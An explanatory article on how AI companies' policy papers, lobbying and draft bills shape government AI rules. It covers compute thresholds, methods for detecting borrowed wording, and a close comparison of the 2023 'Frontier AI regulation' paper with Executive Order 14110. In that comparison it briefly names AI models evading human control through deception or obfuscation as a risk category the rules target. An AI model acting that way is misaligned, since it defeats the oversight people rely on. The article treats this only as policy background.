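# How AI Companies' Policy Papers Shape the Wording of Government AI Rules

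## Who writes AI rules, and where company proposals come in

AI companies take part in writing the rules that govern them. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish policy papers, which propose what governments should do but have no legal force. They also answer official consultations, sign public pledges and send lawmakers draft text. Some of the terms, numbers and sentences in these documents later appear in executive orders, statutes and codes of practice. Companies in other industries do much the same, and such lobbying is generally lawful. It has drawn particular attention in AI because governments are writing many of these rules for the first time and a few companies hold much of the knowledge that the rules depend on.

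Most of the rules at issue concern frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable that exist. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Which models count as frontier changes as new ones come out. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Foundation model is a wider term for any model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. It normally includes frontier models, but most foundation models are much less capable.

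### Who holds the pen

A US executive order is a written directive from the president, though the president rarely writes it. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress, describes the usual process. An agency official or other executive officer writes a first draft, either because the president asked for one or because an agency wants a policy that other agencies will have to follow. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget and coordination office, sends the draft to interested agencies, which argue over the exact wording, commonly through three or more drafts. Justice Department lawyers then check that the order is legal, and the president decides whether to sign it. Much of this process is custom. A 1962 order sets out a formal procedure but no penalty for ignoring it, and presidents have issued important orders without following it. The public has no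 guaranteed chance to comment, so outsiders who want particular wording in an order have to persuade someone in the government to include it.

An executive order has the force of law only where the president draws on a power that comes from the Constitution or from Congress, and a later president can generally revoke it. Joe Biden addressed most of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), to federal agencies. To require companies to report on certain powerful models, he relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. A later president has since revoked the order.

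Anyone may write a federal bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* lists interest groups among those who may take part in drafting, and members can introduce a bill on someone else's behalf by marking it "by request". Before a legislator introduces a bill, its text may circulate for comment as a discussion draft, which has no legal standing.

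Nearly all House members and their staff use the House's own drafting lawyers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014), that office then had about 50 attorneys, who must stay impartial on policy and keep their dealings with members confidential. They also advise on drafts "prepared by others". A company's text can therefore pass through a neutral office and come out in the House's standard legal style, with no public record of where it began. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel does the same work for senators. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in identical form and either get the president's signature or survive a veto. In 2017 and 2018, House members introduced 8,840 measures, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the House passed 1,321 of them.

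State legislatures work in a similar way with fewer staff. Micheli (2020), in *An Introduction To Legislative Drafting*, put California's drafting office at 80 attorneys for 6,000 bills and 10,000 amendments a year, or about 200 texts per attorney. Outsiders can deal with these attorneys directly if a legislator authorizes them to, as Capitol Weekly's *Legislative counsel a tale of the bill drafter* explains. A state law binds companies within the state's reach unless a federal law on the same matter overrides it, which lawyers call preemption. Companies therefore have a strong interest in any federal bill's wording on preemption, since a single broad clause can cancel duties that several states have already imposed.

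Staff at the European Commission, the EU's executive body, write the proposal for an EU regulation. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, each amend it and must then agree on one text. The regulation binds companies directly in every member state. Drafting can continue after the regulation is agreed. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail for developers of general-purpose models to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes itself as the work of hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) created a body within the Commission to implement and enforce its AI rules. A company that fails to change the regulation can still try to influence the code,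 and later how officials interpret it.

Voluntary commitments are the least binding of these documents. Companies write them alone or settle the wording with officials, and signing one creates no new statutory duty. Some government oversight of AI is also voluntary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, does its deeper checks with developers that agree to them, as Sexton notes. Commitments still have some force because journalists and rivals can hold a company to its public word, and legislators can later turn the promise into law.

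### Where a company's words can enter

Published papers are the most visible route for company proposals into AI rules. In June 2026, OpenAI released a policy framework that proposed a stronger CAISI, among other things. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for AI legislation on November 30, 2026, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. Papers like these give officials aims and vocabulary, but often little that a drafter could use unchanged. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reviewer complained that OpenAI's framework "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Someone still has to work out the order of steps, the powers and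 the penalties, and much of the original wording can disappear in the process.

Consultations are more structured. An agency asks for comments, and companies answer alongside everyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) treats such comments as a way of bringing evidence to regulators. Agencies often publish them, so outsiders can compare a comment with the rule that follows. Officials may also have orders to consult companies. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Energy Department to consult private AI laboratories, among others, when it built tools for testing models. He gave Homeland Security a similar instruction for its study of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and told it to set up an advisory board that included private-sector experts. A company that had no part in writing the order could still influence the guidance written under it.

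Private meetings leave much less of a public record. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had been quietly pitching a draft AI safety bill to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the story, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico relied on three anonymous people and a confidential copy of the text. Without the leak, the public would have known Anthropic's general position but not the wording it had proposed.

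Legislative staff sometimes ask for that wording. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that some congressional offices had requested language reflecting Anthropic's approach. He added that his team went too far by producing a complete document, that its preemption language was too broad, and that he had not read it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the text a discussion draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Both accounts can be true, since a company can answer one office's request and then show the result to others. The exchange looks different when an office has chosen to seek help, but whoever writes first still has an advantage. A full draft settles hundreds of small choices, and a busy staff member will probably reopen only some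 of them.

The Anthropic text also shows how proposals in a public paper can become bill text, in this case in about four months. A company spokesperson quoted by Bot Mutiny said the bill represented proposals from a framework Anthropic had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June.

Once a legislator has introduced a bill, companies can write to the sponsor or a committee and ask for particular amendments. A letter might ask for a higher number, a narrower definition, or the removal of a clause. Where the letter is public, it leaves an unusually good trail, because anyone can set the bill before the letter beside the bill after it. (Even a close match leaves room for other explanations, which is why tracing wording needs methods of its own.)

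Pledges shape rules more slowly. Companies first promise, for example, to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they test models for severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Later, a legislator who wants a rule that companies can follow requires what they have already promised. The signatories then have a legal duty whose wording they helped choose. They have already paid much of the cost of complying, while a newcomer may have to build the same system from scratch.

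Wording also spreads when people change jobs. Someone who wrote a company's safety framework and then joins a government office brings along its concepts and its sense of what is practical, even if the two employers never exchange a document. Similarly, former officials who join companies know which arguments and wording will get through an agency's review. This route is the hardest to trace in a text, because a shared phrase may reflect loyalty to the old employer or only the way specialists in a small field talk.

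### Why officials lean on developers

Officials depend on AI developers for information about how a model behaves before its release, what the developers' tests can measure, and how much computing power a training run used. Developers also produce a large share of the published research. A central complaint of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) is that companies facing regulation directly influence the evidence on which regulators would act. The paper argues that a powerful industry has an interest in using doubt to delay rules, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. That comparison is stronger evidence of a motive than of what AI companies have done in any given case.

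Sexton observes that each new generation of models changes the questions policymakers have to ask, and a legislature may take longer to pass a bill than a developer takes to replace the model that prompted it. Government staffs are also small and sometimes have little direct experience with the technology. In September 2026, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorized to use the more advanced tools at the center of the debate. The attorneys who draft bills in Congress and the states are experts in legal language, but few can be expected to know whether a proposed safety test is feasible, which a developer can tell them the same day.

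The information gap is one reason critics see a danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists that gap, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that increase the danger. Officials can still draw on a company's knowledge without accepting its policy. They can use a developer's technical term to impose a duty that the developer opposed, and can check what the company says with academics, rival firms or CAISI's own testers. Company drafting also raises a question of legitimacy, or whether a rule was rightfully made, which is judged by who took part, how openly they made the rule and how well it serves the public.

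### Why definitions and thresholds matter most

A law that applies only to powerful AI models must define which models it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can enforce or comply with such a law without a way to tell whether it covers a given product, and that laws that define technical terms carelessly often fail. The definition matters most to a company because it determines whether the law's duties apply to it at all.

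Many AI laws use a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which a rule applies. Drafters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Suppose a bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to give the government its safety test results before release. Northlake, an imaginary company, used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest model, so it would have to report. It writes to the legislative committee, saying that the bill will burden start-ups and suggesting a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The committee agrees and changes only the threshold, so Northlake would no longer have to report, even though the wording about safety tests is the same.

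Both thresholds in the example are in force today. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had crossed the EU threshold by June 2025, but only a handful had crossed the states' threshold. Projections from the same source show the gap narrowing in relative terms as training runs grow, with 357 models above the lower threshold and 239 above the higher one by 2030. A fixed threshold that exempts most developers one year can cover many of them a few years later, so companies have a reason to care who can change it. EU officials can adjust the threshold and add models below it based on what those models can do. According to Sexton, the two state laws don't explicitly provide for adding models by capability.

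Biden's 2023 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and partly by ability, such as high performance at tasks that would help non-experts make biological weapons. Safety features did not exempt a model that had such an ability. For the reporting duty, the order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a much lower one, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department was to replace these figures with its own technical conditions and keep them up to date, so companies could try to influence both the order and what Commerce wrote next.

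Some scholars would have the law define the developers it covers instead of the models. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes that a statute on frontier development cover large AI developers as entities, much as American law already treats insurers and financial firms. Under such a statute, Northlake's letter would have been about a different number, perhaps its annual research spending, and a small laboratory with one very capable model might have had no need to write.

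## How borrowed wording is detected and what it proves

Text reuse is the reappearance of one document's wording in a later one, with or without credit. Computers can search thousands of bills for it in a few hours. Showing that a law's drafters took its wording from a company's paper is harder and usually requires evidence from outside the two texts.

### Counting shared wording

Most methods begin by cutting each text into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words, called n-grams. Suppose Northlake, the imaginary company, publishes a paper with this sentence: "Developers shall test each covered model for dangerous capabilities before release." A year later a bill reads: "A developer must test each covered model for dangerous capabilities before public release and report the results." If the sequences are three words long, Northlake's first two are "developers shall test" and "shall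 test each". Its 11 words make 9 sequences, and the bill's 17 words make 15. The two sentences share six sequences, from "test each covered" to "dangerous capabilities before".

Two-thirds of Northlake's sentence (6 out of 9) is in the bill, and 40% of the bill's sentence (6 out of 15) is in Northlake's. In real documents, the two shares can differ widely. A 300-page law might contain all of a one-page company proposal, which would still make up less than 1% of the law.

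The length of the sequences also matters, because short ones match by chance and long ones miss edited copies. The two sentences share at most eight consecutive words, so a search for six-word sequences would catch the overlap, but a search for ten-word sequences would not.

Researchers use alignment to match passages that have been lightly edited. The best-known method, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, comes from genetics, where biologists use it to compare DNA and protein sequences. It finds the highest-scoring stretch shared by two texts, adding points for matches and subtracting them for differences. Suppose a matching word adds 2 points and a changed, added or missing word subtracts 1. Northlake's sentence and the bill match for eight words starting at "test", differ by the added "public", and match again at "release", for a score of 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. If the program first reduces words to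 their stems, "developers" and "developer" also match. The stretch then starts at the beginning of Northlake's sentence, which adds 2 points for that match and subtracts 1 for the difference between "shall" and "must", raising the score to 18.

These scores don't reflect how much an edit matters in law. Changing "shall" to "must" normally leaves a duty in place, while changing it to "should" turns the duty into advice, but either change lowers the score by one point.

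### Shared subjects and shared wording

Other methods use embeddings. A language model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists, even if they have few words in common. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) split 91 AI policies into 1,854 overlapping chunks of 200 words and used embeddings to compare each chunk with descriptions of 31 policy elements, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Each policy's score for an element came from its best-matching chunk.

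Carvão and colleagues score California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act within two points of each other, on a 100-point scale, in each of five broad policy areas. The two laws evidently cover much the same topics, but the scores might look the same whether New York's drafters copied California's sentences or wrote every one of their own. Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores show only that a topic is present, and do not distinguish a provision that restricts something from one that promotes or exempts it.

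Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP*, used embeddings to compare lobby groups' papers with the speeches and amendments of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). A speech in favor of raising a tax could match a paper arguing for a cut. They added a second model to screen out contradictions, but still cautioned against treating a match as influence without further investigation. Embeddings are most useful for finding passages to read side by side, especially where a drafting office has rewritten a proposal in its own style and kept few of the original words.

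### Earlier searches for copied wording

The European Commission proposed a new data protection regulation in January 2012, and companies lobbied hard against parts of it. Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law* reports that Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, noticed that some MEPs' amendments closely resembled papers from Amazon, eBay and other lobbyists. The website LobbyPlag, launched in February 2013, set the lobby papers and the amendments side by side. The Daily Dot reported that LobbyPlag had found 64 instances of identical text.

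Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reports that 19 MEPs were involved, and that the British Conservative Malcolm Harbour had the most industry amendments, with 14. Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) says 25.45% of Harbour's amendments contained lobby content, which fits 14 out of 55. So most of his amendments had no match in the lobby papers LobbyPlag collected.

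The passages themselves are more informative than the totals, because a count of copied words would miss changes like the following two. Harbour and a colleague took a definition of pseudonymous data word for word from the American Chamber of Commerce, then added a clause that weakened the protection further. On another point, Harbour was more moderate than the lobbyists. The Commission wrote that certain companies "shall" appoint a data protection officer, the Chamber and the European Banking Federation wanted "may", and Harbour proposed "should".

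EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that the Parliament's internal market committee had adopted amendments written by Amazon, eBay and the Chamber. The amendments entered only that committee's opinion, because the civil liberties committee led on the law. Most of these accounts come from groups that were campaigning for stronger privacy rules. MEPs on their side also borrowed wording. The Civic Tech Field Guide notes that LobbyPlag found text copied from privacy organizations too.

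In 2019, USA Today and The Arizona Republic published the results of a much larger search, which compared nearly a million bills, mostly from US state legislatures, with more than 2,100 model bills, which are templates that interest groups write for legislators to adapt. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the program compared a bill with a model only if they shared a keyword. It then reduced words to their stems and looked for shared strings of at least six words. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the longest shared string and the number of shorter ones, and the reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

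By that standard, legislators introduced at least 10,000 copied bills in eight years, and more than 2,100 of them became law, according to The Rural Blog (2019). The copied bills were about 1% of those searched. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were probably copies too, and a separate analysis by the Center for Public Integrity found tens of thousands. The total therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. It also depends on which model bills the analyst has, and many groups keep theirs private.

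Political scientists have traced the origins of parts of a law by looking for reused text. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) divided every version of every bill from the 2009–10 US Congress into 119,704 sections. They looked for shared sequences of ten words and used Smith-Waterman alignment to extend each match. Of the 432 substantive sections in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own.

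People read 3,400 of the stronger matches and found a shared policy idea in only about 16%. The largest group of matches was boilerplate, the standard legal language that sets up commissions or requires reports. After being trained to remove most of the boilerplate, the program caught 97% of the shared ideas, but about a third of the matches it flagged were still false. The dissertation *Using Ideas As My Maps* extends this kind of tracing to testimony at congressional hearings, where company executives often appear.

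*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, is the broadest search so far for borrowed wording in AI law. It covers 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. The researchers compared sentences of at least ten words with three model bills, and called a bill highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences had an 80% match in it. Twelve bills were highly similar to a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. Nine were highly similar to a model that the human resources company Workday had reportedly written and promoted, and four to one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group.

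All nine Workday matches were state bills. Five dated from 2024 and only one from early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the drop. An earlier investigation by the news site The Record had found six state bills similar to Workday's. The new study's results were largely the same, but a Connecticut bill on The Record's list fell short of the study's threshold for a match, and an Oklahoma bill not on the list met it.

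### Why a match can mislead

Two similar documents may both have drawn on an earlier text, known as a common source. In the data protection amendments, three British MEPs proposed the same wording on lower fines that the American Chamber of Commerce and DigitalEurope, another industry group, had both put forward. The text alone can't show which group the MEPs got it from, or whether they got it from each other. With AI rules, the common source could be a technical standard, an academic paper or an older law that both company staff and officials had read. The best check is to search for the phrase in everything published before the company's paper.

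Officials may also have influenced the company first. An agency might describe its plans in a speech or a private meeting, and a company might then publish a paper that uses the agency's terms before the rule comes out. The company would then look like the source of the wording. Wilkerson and colleagues raise the same difficulty with bills, because a bill that becomes law may have shaped the bills that seem to be its sources. Publication dates only partly establish who used the wording first, since drafts often circulate for months before publication.

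Selective presentation can also make matches look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose an analyst checks 200 phrases from a company paper against a long regulation, and each phrase has a 1% chance of being there by coincidence. On average, two would match even if the drafters had never seen the paper. If the analyst shows only those two, they could look like proof of copying. A fair comparison also covers the company's proposals that the government left out, and checks whether papers from rivals or critics match just as well. Pham and colleagues' comparison of three model bills is useful here because it shows that legislators borrowed from a civil rights group at least as often as from a company.

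### How much a rare phrase adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a shared phrase suggests that a rule's drafters used a company's paper. It is the chance of finding the phrase in the rule if they used the paper, divided by the chance of finding it if they did not.

Suppose the phrase "risk assessment" would appear in 90% of rules whose drafters had used the paper and in 60% of rules whose drafters had not. The phrase would then be 1.5 times as likely to appear when drafters had used the paper. An unusual eight-word definition from the paper might appear in only 30% of the first group but in 0.3% of the second, making it 100 times as likely. The definition is strong evidence because it would rarely appear in rules whose drafters had not used the paper.

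Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the drafters used the paper, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Finding "risk assessment" in the rule raises the probability to only about 27%, while finding the odd definition raises it to about 96%. But if a well-known think tank report had already used the same definition, drafters who had never read the company's paper might have a 10% chance of including it. The ratio would then fall to 3, and the probability would rise to only about 43%.

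The ratios for several shared phrases can be multiplied together only if the phrases are independent. Someone who copies a paragraph from any source copies all the phrases in it, so five matches in one paragraph may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Some text-analysis programs also give more weight to rare terms. Carvão and colleagues use a standard weighting called TF-IDF, which multiplies a term's frequency in one document by a measure of its rarity in the whole collection. In a simple version, the rarity measure is the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the term. In a collection of 1,000 documents, using base-2 logarithms, the rarity measure is 1 for a term found in 500 documents and about 9 for a term found in two.

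### Four kinds of evidence

A shared idea is the weakest evidence that a company's paper shaped a rule. Many people can independently propose that developers report serious accidents, and the government may have thought of it first. But a shared idea is sometimes the only evidence left, because government lawyers have rewritten the paper's wording.

Shared distinctive wording is better evidence of borrowing than shared common wording, because drafters could have found it in fewer places. Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, shares distinctive phrases with a paper by authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere. But wording alone doesn't show who borrowed from whom or rule out a common source.

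Documented transmission means there is a record that the company's text reached the people writing the rule, such as a letter to a committee, a comment in an agency's files or an email. The record shows that the drafters could have used the text, though officials receive far more proposals than they adopt. Such records are scarce for model bills. Michael Squires, who worked on the 2019 investigation, said in the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022) that almost nobody documents when a copycat bill changes hands.

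The strongest evidence is testimony from the drafters, or a series of drafts that shows when the wording first appeared. Wilkerson and colleagues found both a textual match and a public statement for the Affordable Care Act provision that requires larger employers to give nursing mothers break time. Representative Carolyn Maloney's website said the provision came from her own earlier bill. But politicians have reasons to claim credit, and they may have equally good reasons to deny that a lobbyist wrote their text. Some don't remember. Marco Maas, who set up LobbyPlag, told The Independent that one German MEP had no idea where the wording of his amendment came from.

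Comparing successive drafts of a bill can help trace a phrase to its source without relying on anyone's memory. If a phrase is missing from the March draft, a company proposes it in a letter in April, and it appears in the May draft, the drafters probably took it from the letter. The main remaining doubt is whether someone else proposed the same words that April, so the other letters to the committee are worth reading too.

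## The 2023 frontier AI paper and Biden's executive order

On July 6, 2023, OpenAI published a paper on how governments could regulate the most capable AI models. On October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of such models to report to the federal government. The two documents share several phrases and a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They differ most on licensing, which the paper put forward as an option and the order left out.

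### A paper with company authors

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) has twenty-four authors. Eight listed an AI developer among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft, and one Cohere For AI, the research lab of the developer Cohere. A ninth, who listed Harvard, did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The other fifteen came from universities, research institutes, nonprofits and a law firm. A note on contributions credits three people with significant writing and research. Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe worked at OpenAI. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and also listed the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

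Some people were listed as authors for giving detailed feedback or joining a workshop on a draft. The paper therefore carries a disclaimer that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's employer. So it was not the official position of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although OpenAI lists it among its own publications. In a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, three of the authors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, wrote that company staff bring expertise but that their involvement raises a "healthy" suspicion that the paper leans toward company interests.

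The paper defines "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Under that definition, even the best model in the world would not count if there were no good reason to think it could do such harm. Some authors would have preferred a definition that covered any attempt to push general capabilities past the state of the art. The group saw no sign that any broadly capable model of mid-2023 was dangerous enough to qualify, and aimed its proposals at the next generation.

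Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why rules about how people use AI would not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find a better way to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, because people keep finding ways around safeguards. Models also spread quickly, through theft, imitation or open release. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites.

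They proposed a regulatory system with three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Experts from industry, academia and civil society would develop safety standards, which could later become legal requirements.
- **Visibility.** Developers would register and report to regulators, who could then see what companies were building.
- **Compliance.** Governments would make sure developers met the standards, by means ranging from voluntary certification to penalties and licenses.

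Licensing was the strictest option. A company would need the government's permission to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug maker needs approval to sell a new drug. It might also need permission to develop one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. Anderljung and colleagues cited precedents in American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They would have reserved licensing for the highest-risk models, and thought that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies.

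The group called its definition "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes" and wanted a wider range of people to help decide which models the rules should cover. In an appendix, it explained that a legal definition should let developers tell before they train a model whether the rules will apply to it, which is difficult if the answer depends on what the finished model can do.

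### The two definitions

Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines the dual-use foundation model. *Lineage Entries*, a set of short histories of AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, traces the category to older security rules for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and to the AI safety debates of the time. It does not mention the 2023 frontier AI paper, so the case for a connection between the paper and the order rests mainly on comparing the two texts.

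| Subject | 2023 paper | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Cyberattacks | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", in a footnote | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets |
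| Weapons | Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons | Making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Disinformation | Persuasive disinformation | Not in the definition |
| Training | "trained on broad data", quoted from Stanford researchers | "trained on broad data", generally with self-supervision |
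| Size | No minimum number of parameters | At least tens of billions of parameters |
| Harm | Severe risks to public safety | A serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety |

The wording on human control is the best evidence of borrowing. The paper uses the phrase "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the executive order repeats it with "or" in place of "and". Most writers would just write "through deception", and few would add "means of" or pair deception with obfuscation. The change to "or" looks like a lawyer's edit, since "and" might have excluded a model that deceived people without obfuscating anything.

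The cyber phrase is identical in both texts but less distinctive, because security specialists routinely talk about discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its place in a footnote also suggests that either someone read very carefully or both groups used a third document. On weapons, the texts share an idea more than wording, and the idea was common in Washington that summer. In their annotations of the order for *Noteworthy* (2023), CNAS staff recalled that Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised it at a Senate hearing in July, where he suggested that AI tools could dramatically speed up work on biological weapons within two to three years.

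Without disinformation, the list in Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary also has the same sequence as the executive order's, from weapons to cyberattacks to evading human control. This adds little evidence that the paper influenced the order's wording, because three items can appear in only six sequences and weapons are a natural place to start.

Two other parts of the definition predate the paper. The Stanford researchers who coined the term "foundation model" defined it as a model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to many tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word, without human labels. The order has the same elements in the same sequence and also includes the word "generally". Anderljung and colleagues credit the Stanford definition in their paper, so the order's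 drafters could have found it there or in the original.

The other is the order's list of harms, which includes "national economic security, national public health or safety". Those words come from the definition of critical infrastructure in the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act, which the order cites a few lines earlier. They are the longest phrase borrowed in the order's definition, and a government lawyer probably added them.

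The matches with the paper are all too short to be found by a search for shared ten-word sequences, like the one Wilkerson and colleagues ran on the 2010 health care law. The order is also very long (Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, citing the Brookings Institution, calls it the longest ever written), which makes chance matches more likely. But these matches all fall within one definition of fewer than 200 words, and coincidence is a poor explanation for the odd phrase about deception.

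Officials also dropped disinformation from the list, and the order deals with AI-generated content elsewhere, mainly through labeling. The drafters' reasons are not public, but requiring companies to report on models because they are persuasive might have led to a free-speech challenge. Officials added radiological and nuclear weapons, which completed the standard government category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They also added the verbs "acquire" and "use", so the definition covered obtaining a weapon and attacking with it as well as making one.

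The order also covers models that could easily be modified to become dangerous, and models with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. Both points fit concerns in the paper, which describes how further training can give a released model new abilities and how users defeat safeguards. On these points, the two texts share reasoning but not wording.

Lenhart and colleagues report that rights, labor and digital justice organizations criticized the executive order for building its most concrete category of model around national security alone. The organizations thought this left surveillance, discrimination and harm to workers to weaker parts of the policy. Anderljung and colleagues had also focused on catastrophic harm in their July paper, and acknowledged that their proposal would leave many other harms unaddressed.

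### Where 10²⁶ came from

If a rule defines models by what they can do, a company cannot know in advance whether it will have to report. The paper's Appendix A therefore considers compute as a substitute. Developers know roughly how much compute a planned training run will use, and models trained with more compute tend to have broader and stronger abilities. Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation, but as one simple option they suggested that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount, "for example" 10²⁶ FLOP, might be dangerous enough to regulate. They also suggested exempting models below about the same figure, partly to spare small companies and academics. A training run of that size would have cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone.

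The order's interim threshold was also 10²⁶ operations, and the reasons for it match the paper's. According to the paper, 10²⁶ was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model. Administration officials said they chose the threshold to capture future systems but not existing ones, according to CNAS. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its best model at the time, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. CNAS estimated that the compute used for large models was doubling roughly every 10 months. At that rate, it would grow from GPT-4's level to the threshold in about 23 months.

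The shared reasoning makes the number weaker evidence of copying. Anyone looking for a round figure above GPT-4's training compute would probably have chosen 10²⁶, the next power of ten. The drafters could have taken it from the paper or quickly worked it out themselves from a published estimate of that compute.

Much of the detail around the order's threshold has no counterpart in the paper. The drafters counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which made it harder to avoid the threshold by using a different kind of arithmetic. They also set a much lower threshold for biology models. Tim Fist of CNAS, one of the paper's 24 authors, thought this made sense because a specialized model could do a lot of harm without being large.

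The drafters also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center with fast networking. Fist calculated that such a cluster would need around 50,000 of the best chips then available. Running at 30% of capacity, it could train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in about 40 days (3.5 million seconds × 0.3 × 10²⁰ ≈ 10²⁶). Whoever chose the two thresholds had worked out how they fit together, which the paper would not have helped them do.

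Anderljung and colleagues foresaw two problems with any compute threshold. First, better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so increasingly dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. The paper suggested a formula that would lower the threshold over time. The order instead left updates to the Commerce Department, which was more flexible but relied on officials to make them. Second, someone could take an openly released model trained with compute just under the threshold and train it past the limit. The paper suggested minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount, but the order's reporting duty has no such lower tier.

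### Reporting without a license

Section 4.2 of the order resembles the paper's second building block. Anderljung and colleagues had listed several ways to give regulators more information: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. Biden chose mandatory reporting. Companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showed an intent to, had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they kept the weights secure, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, along with any steps taken in response.

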